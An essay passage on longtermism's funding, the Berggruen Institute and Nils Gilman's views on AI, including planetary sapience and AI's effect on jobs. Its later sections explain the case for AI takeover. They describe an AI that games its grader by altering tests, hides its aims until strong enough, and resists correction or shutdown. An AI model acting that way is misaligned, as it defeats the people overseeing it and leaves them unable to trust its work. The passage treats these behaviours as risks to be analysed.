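Other critics say that longtermism serves tech elites, mostly citing its funding as evidence. In the 2021 Current Affairs article, Torres had already drawn attention to money from Musk and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Torres also recalled the controversy over "earning to give", the advice that young people should take well-paid jobs, even on Wall Street or in petrochemicals, and donate part of their income.

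Bankman-Fried became the best-known person to follow that advice. MacAskill suggested it to him when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He went to work at a Wall Street trading firm and later founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects, with MacAskill as an adviser. By September the fund had committed about $160 million.

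Nearly $14 million of this was for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) also lists $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised, and roughly $7 million for fellowships, prizes and similar things at organisations with which he was affiliated. The three sums come to about $36 million, more than a fifth of everything the fund had committed. Advisers to a fund naturally know and trust the groups they work with, which is also why many foundations make them step aside from such decisions.

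FTX collapsed within a week in early November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their money to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

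In September 2022, before FTX collapsed, a writer using the name Sven Rone warned that the effective altruism movement relied heavily on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried and did not seem to recognise the "potential conflicts with its stated mission" (quoted in Carmichael (2023), *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*). This warning about dependence would have been right even if FTX had been honest.

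A funder's interest doesn't make a belief false, though. Bostrom's multiplication gives the same answer whoever pays for the paper, and he published it six years before FTX existed. Crary, a critic of longtermism, calls the explanation that it flatters donors correct as far as it goes but "desperately incomplete".

Funding also matters because so much of longtermism depends on judgement. Nobody can measure a tiny cut in the risk of extinction, so a donor has to trust the people who say that a grant will probably achieve one. It is reasonable to trust them somewhat less if their salaries or their patron's fortune depend on the answer. The right response is to get a second opinion from someone with nothing at stake, but such people are hard to find in a field where a handful of donors pay most of the researchers.

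It is also unclear which belief about AI would serve a rich technologist's financial interests. FTX put about $500 million into the AI company Anthropic, and Tallinn led an earlier round of investment in it. Warnings that AI could end the human race may raise the value of such investments, since these warnings make the product sound powerful and may bring in rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But they may also persuade a government to stop the product altogether, which would be ruinous for an investor. So an investor's interests don't determine what he will say.

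Some of the people who fear AI most have turned against the companies building it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He went further in October 2026 with "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", which urged safety-minded staff at the leading labs to quit. That advice seems very unlikely to serve the labs or their investors. A critic could still say that fear of AI helped the companies recruit such people, but that is a much narrower claim than saying that this fear serves elites.

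### Gilman and his own patron

Gilman's question about who benefits also applies to his own employer, the Berggruen Institute, whose founder, Nicolas Berggruen, is a billionaire. Berggruen and Gilman are executive producers of the podcast that warns about technologists. In April 2026 the institute used it to interview Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, and Hartmut Neven, the founder of Google's Quantum AI lab. Donors to the Long Now series where Gilman gave his talk on planetary time include the technology entrepreneurs Kim Polese and Garrett Gruener. Brand, one of the seven on Gilman's list, also co-founded Global Business Network, where Gilman used to work.

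In 2021 the institute even awarded its annual $1 million philosophy prize to Peter Singer, whose ideas gave rise to effective altruism, and he gave the money away.

The institute's reliance on one rich man is similar to the FTX case, though nothing here resembles FTX's fraud. Gilman's defence is partly that Berggruen is an unusual patron. Gilman told Roueché that when he met Berggruen, he asked how Berggruen wanted people to remember the institute in 50 years. Berggruen said as a place where the most interesting people were asking the most interesting questions. Gilman found this remarkable because funders usually have something specific to promote, such as tax cuts for the rich.

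The institute's choice of the philosopher Michael Sandel for its 2025 prize is some evidence of this open-mindedness. Sandel argues that the belief in letting the "best" rise to the top has turned economic inequality into a moral judgement on the losers. Still, a patron who leaves the conclusions open can choose the people who will reach them. The Future Fund also ran an open call and funded a wide variety of projects.

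Gilman also defended the institute's "unquestionably elite" theory of change. He told Roueché that profound change usually combines pressure from the top and the bottom, and his main example was the American civil rights movement. Thurgood Marshall spent 20 years in the courts working towards the ruling against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, while Martin Luther King led marches. Change can also start far from power, as hip-hop did in Brooklyn and the Bronx in the 1970s. Gilman sees the same combination in Trump, who took control at the top with the support of a movement of previously scattered people.

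The history is sound, but Marshall is an awkward model for a think tank. He worked for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which had hundreds of thousands of members, and he represented families who had asked for his help and could have dismissed him. The Berggruen Institute has no such members or clients, so it has only the elite half of Gilman's combination so far. If its scholars misjudge what a fishing village or a coal town needs, nobody there can replace them.

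Gilman thinks a policy intellectual can keep unfashionable ideas alive in the meantime. He follows the example of Milton Friedman, with whom he disagrees about almost everything. *Capitalism and Freedom* was far outside the academic mainstream when it came out in the early 1960s, but 25 years later Friedman had a Nobel prize and a great deal of influence. Gilman admitted to Roueché that he may be "whistling past the political graveyard", but he expects planetary ideas to seem much more relevant after the next crisis. Friedman also had financial support. His book grew out of lectures sponsored by the Volker Fund, which spent a Kansas City furniture fortune on free-market thinkers. That money helped keep his ideas in circulation until politicians wanted them, but economists still had to work out which of them were right.

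## AI within the planetary view, 2025 and 2026

Gilman is much warmer about AI than about the people who sell it. He told the host Matthew Sheffield in Flux's *In the AI-powered job market, knowing what truth looks like will matter most* (2026), a podcast interview from May, that he uses AI for his own research. He double-checks its work because it sometimes invents citations, but he adds that human research assistants need checking too. His plans for the planet also include AI, because an institution that set the world's carbon budget or watched for new viruses would need far more information than people could collect and interpret unaided.

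### Planetary sapience

The term "planetary sapience" comes from Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who also directs a programme at the Berggruen Institute. In his 2021 Noema essay *Planetary Sapience*, he imagines a sped-up film of the Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. Volcanoes erupt, continents drift and life appears. In the last moments, satellites rise and cables wrap the land and seas. Bratton calls this layer a "smart exoskeleton", with which the planet has begun to learn about itself. Nobody can feel the Earth's average temperature rise by one degree in a century. Scientists found the change by combining measurements from all over the world in computer models, so Bratton counts the idea of climate change as an achievement of planetary-scale computing.

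He wants people to use this machinery for "terraforming" the Earth, by which he means deliberately reshaping it after centuries of doing so largely by accident. His tools range from automation and geoengineering to gene therapies and migration into space. Gilman's usage is more modest. In *The Maturing Technosphere*, he defines planetary sapience as the planet's ability to understand "its own hyper-complex functioning" through sensors, networks and computers. He hopes it will lead to a "mature technosphere", meaning technology in a stable balance with the rest of life.

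His example is Earth AI, which Google launched in the autumn of 2025. It combines models of planet-wide imagery, population data and environmental data. An agent that runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, splits a question into steps and calls on the models it needs. One of the harder questions in Google's paper is which Indian cities have the most vulnerable people at high risk of flooding by a given date. To answer it, the agent needs a flood forecast, a map of where vulnerable people live and a way to lay one over the other.

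Gardels, who edits Noema, adds Microsoft's Aurora, which came out in May 2025, as a second example in *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*. Conventional weather forecasting solves physical equations on a supercomputer, while Aurora learned patterns from more than a million hours of geophysical data. Its developers report in Nature that it beat the forecasts in regular use for air quality, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. That could matter a great deal to a country that can't afford a supercomputer. Gardels also expects more from planetary sapience than Gilman does in his post. He writes that human, machine and Earth intelligences might one day merge and keep the planet in balance.

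Keeping something in balance takes action as well as knowledge. Earth AI and Aurora provide knowledge, as a thermometer does, but a thermostat also needs a switch. Scientists have measured global warming for decades while emissions kept rising. In *Noema II Planetary Realism* (2021), the Berggruen Institute magazine issue that featured Bratton's ideas, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil emphasized reducing consumption more than complex technology.

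Somebody also has to choose a thermostat's setting, and people can disagree about what it should be. Gilman criticised Silicon Valley's thinkers for assuming that emergent AI could spare people that kind of political argument, and planetary sapience is open to the same criticism. Gardels acknowledges the danger in *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, where he recalls a 1989 conversation in which the social critic Ivan Illich predicted "technologically assisted management of man from sperm to worm".

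Much of Earth AI's data comes from American government agencies, which supply weather records, health statistics and census figures. Gilman warns that the reliability of this data is now "at grave risk". If a flood map relies on a bad census, boats will go to the wrong districts, however good the model is. Depending on American data is awkward for a planetary tool, because one national government can make the tool unreliable.

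### Who owns the robots?

In *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, a Noema essay from April 2026, Gilman argues that AI will change most office jobs more than it abolishes them. When one ingredient of a job becomes cheap, the others become more valuable. If a machine can draft a contract in minutes, a lawyer earns her fee by foreseeing which clause will cause political trouble and by negotiating a settlement. Gilman calls the result the "judgment economy". He rejects a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI would automate most or all white-collar tasks within 18 months. He writes that the change will probably be bigger than the arrival of the internet, but "perhaps less catastrophic than the doomsayers suggest". These doomsayers fear for people's jobs and their ability to reason, and the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

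The argument works only while machines remain worse than people at judgment. Similarly, railways at first created more work for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations, until motor lorries could do that work. Gilman acknowledges this limit by inserting "(yet)" five times into statements about what AI can't do, and he admits at the end that progress may make those statements outdated.

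Gilman is more worried about who gets the money. He repeats a question that Gardels often asks, "who will own the robots?", and calls it perhaps the most important political-economic question of our time. If a few very rich people take all the profit while millions lose their livelihoods, Gilman expects "political revolt or worse".

Those are Gilman's words, but the similar complaint about corporate power in the summary of his Futurology episode with Nick Srnicek is not a quotation from him. Srnicek, a scholar at King's College London, is known for arguing that the left should fight for technology that reduces work. According to the Berggruen Institute, his new book, *Silicon Empires*, follows Silicon Valley's shift from online platforms to physical infrastructure. In both men's accounts, the robots' owners stay in charge, whereas in an AI takeover the owners would lose control too.

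### Seth and Chalmers on machine minds

In December 2025 Gilman interviewed Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, about the danger of mistaking AI for a person. In the Berggruen Institute's summary of the episode, Seth argues that chatbots are uncanny enough to win people's sympathy but have no inner life. If people start caring for machines, they may care less for one another. Seth had made the case against conscious machines at length in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the institute's 2025 essay prize. A month later Gilman interviewed the philosopher David Chalmers, who is more open to the possibility of machine consciousness.

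The two summaries describe the guests' views but not Gilman's. With Flux, he came slightly closer to stating his own. During a long speech about philosophy, Sheffield remarked that AI systems aren't conscious. Gilman said "I think that's exactly right" and then talked about liberal education.

Consciousness matters less to the takeover argument than it may seem, since a chess program can win without feeling anything. Seth's warning is still relevant in one respect, because people who believe a machine can suffer may hesitate to switch it off.

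### The case for an AI takeover

Gilman told Flux about meeting a contractor who might work on his house. He wanted to hear her ideas, but mostly he was deciding whether to trust her with his keys while he was travelling and couldn't watch her. She was trying to sell herself to him. He tells the story to show why people will still want to meet face to face. Though he doesn't draw the comparison, the story also illustrates the main worry about AI takeover, because a client who hires on interviews alone will get people who are good at interviews, whether or not they can be trusted unsupervised.

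Developers train advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI, and it can only score what it can detect. Suppose a system has to repair some software, and its score depends on whether the software passes a set of tests. It can repair the software or alter the tests so that the broken software passes. If the grader doesn't detect the change to the tests, both approaches get full marks, and altering the tests may be less work.

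A system that had learned to help people and one that had learned to get high scores would behave alike wherever the grader judged correctly, but the score-seeker would score higher wherever the grader made mistakes. Training would therefore tend to favour the score-seeker. Developers can penalise the tricks they catch, but that may only teach a system to avoid getting caught.

With a weak system, the result is bad software. The danger grows as systems become able to plan far ahead, operate computers without supervision and outdo people at most tasks. A system that pursues high scores could get them by taking control of the grading, and anyone who might correct it or switch it off would be an obstacle. A system that understood this would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so years of good behaviour would be little evidence that it was safe.

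Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, has grown much more worried about such an outcome. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) told a workshop that his talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end". In September 2026, however, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He warned that "most people could die" and said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

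These are expert judgements, as Ord's estimates were, and "meaningful" isn't a number. The argument about training is a reason to expect some score-seeking, but it doesn't show how strong the tendency will be or whether a score-seeker would go as far as resisting correction.

A score-seeker might even be fairly easy to manage, because the people who control its scores have power over it. The reply is that this power lasts only as long as the system can't take control of the scores itself, and nobody knows how long that will be.

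### Gilman on takeover

In 2021 Gilman and Blake had accepted that AI might pass beyond human control. By May 2026 Gilman seemed much less concerned. When Sheffield told him that AI was a way for people to augment their own minds and not an alien intelligence that would take over the world, Gilman replied, "I largely agree with that." He then discussed how people lose the skills they hand over to machines, as he had lost the habit of making mental maps of cities. Later, in his only known comment on doomers, he said he didn't expect many apologies from "the AI doomer or boomer crowd" when the world gets "neither doom nor cornucopian plenitude".

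So he leans towards rejecting the conclusion but does not address the argument for it. Neither the interview nor the career essay discusses what goals a system might learn through reinforcement learning.

Some of Gilman's remarks could support a reply. He told Flux that current models lack a "world model", an understanding of the wider setting that would let them check their words against reality. A system without one would struggle to overthrow anybody. But Gilman offers this to explain AI's mistakes, and in the essay he qualifies it with a "(yet)". Sheffield also called AI "a normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that society absorbs even powerful technologies slowly and so has time to control them. That argument would at least directly address Christiano's warning about the very near term, but Gilman didn't take it up.

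He also warned Sheffield that the way early users adopt a technology reveals little about its effects at scale, and this counts against his own confidence. Airbnb began as a way for travellers to find a cheap bed and meet people, but as it grew, landlords took city-centre flats off the market and governments had to legislate. By the same reasoning, AI's usefulness to a careful historian in 2026 reveals little about what huge numbers of unsupervised systems would do.

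### Global or planetary?

Blake and Gilman's test is whether people intend a flow across borders. By that test, AI looks global, because engineers build it on purpose and companies sell it around the world. A loss of control over AI looks planetary, because nobody would intend it and no border would contain it. Both classifications are inferences, and Gilman may not accept the second. The Berggruen Institute's description of a book series he edits ties "distinctly planetary" challenges to the destabilisation of the Earth's biogeochemical systems, and an AI could seize power without disturbing the carbon cycle. Bratton comes closer to the language of existential risk when he writes that planetary intelligence must change course "or risk extinction". But he is thinking mainly of ecological damage and violence, and he looks forward to "the liberation of synthetic intelligence", which is close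 to what Christiano fears.

Planetary subsidiarity gives a sensible answer about who should handle the problem. A school can decide whether its pupils may use chatbots, and a national government can tax the profits of automation. But no country can protect itself from a system that escapes in another, so a planetary institution would have to set the limit on dangerous training, just as it would set the carbon budget. If countries exceed their carbon budget by 2%, the world gets slightly warmer and they can cut more next year, whereas a single company that broke an AI limit might cause a catastrophe. An AI limit might be easier to enforce, however, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, and their data centres are hard to hide.

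The planetary view helps less in deciding how seriously to take the risk. Gilman wants governments to act on provisional knowledge and correct themselves as they learn, as cities did with Airbnb. Those cities could still pass laws after they had lost flats to short-term lets. If Christiano is right, a government that waited for similar proof about AI would lose the power to act on it.

Planetary sapience also makes the question harder to set aside, because it relies on the same technology. Earth AI's agent runs on Gemini, a general-purpose model of the kind the takeover argument is about. Gilman warns about corrupted data going into such a system, but a model that had learned to produce answers its graders rated highly could give bad answers even from perfect data. People could soon check a flood forecast against the river, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a 50-year plan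 for cutting emissions was sound or only looked sound to its graders.
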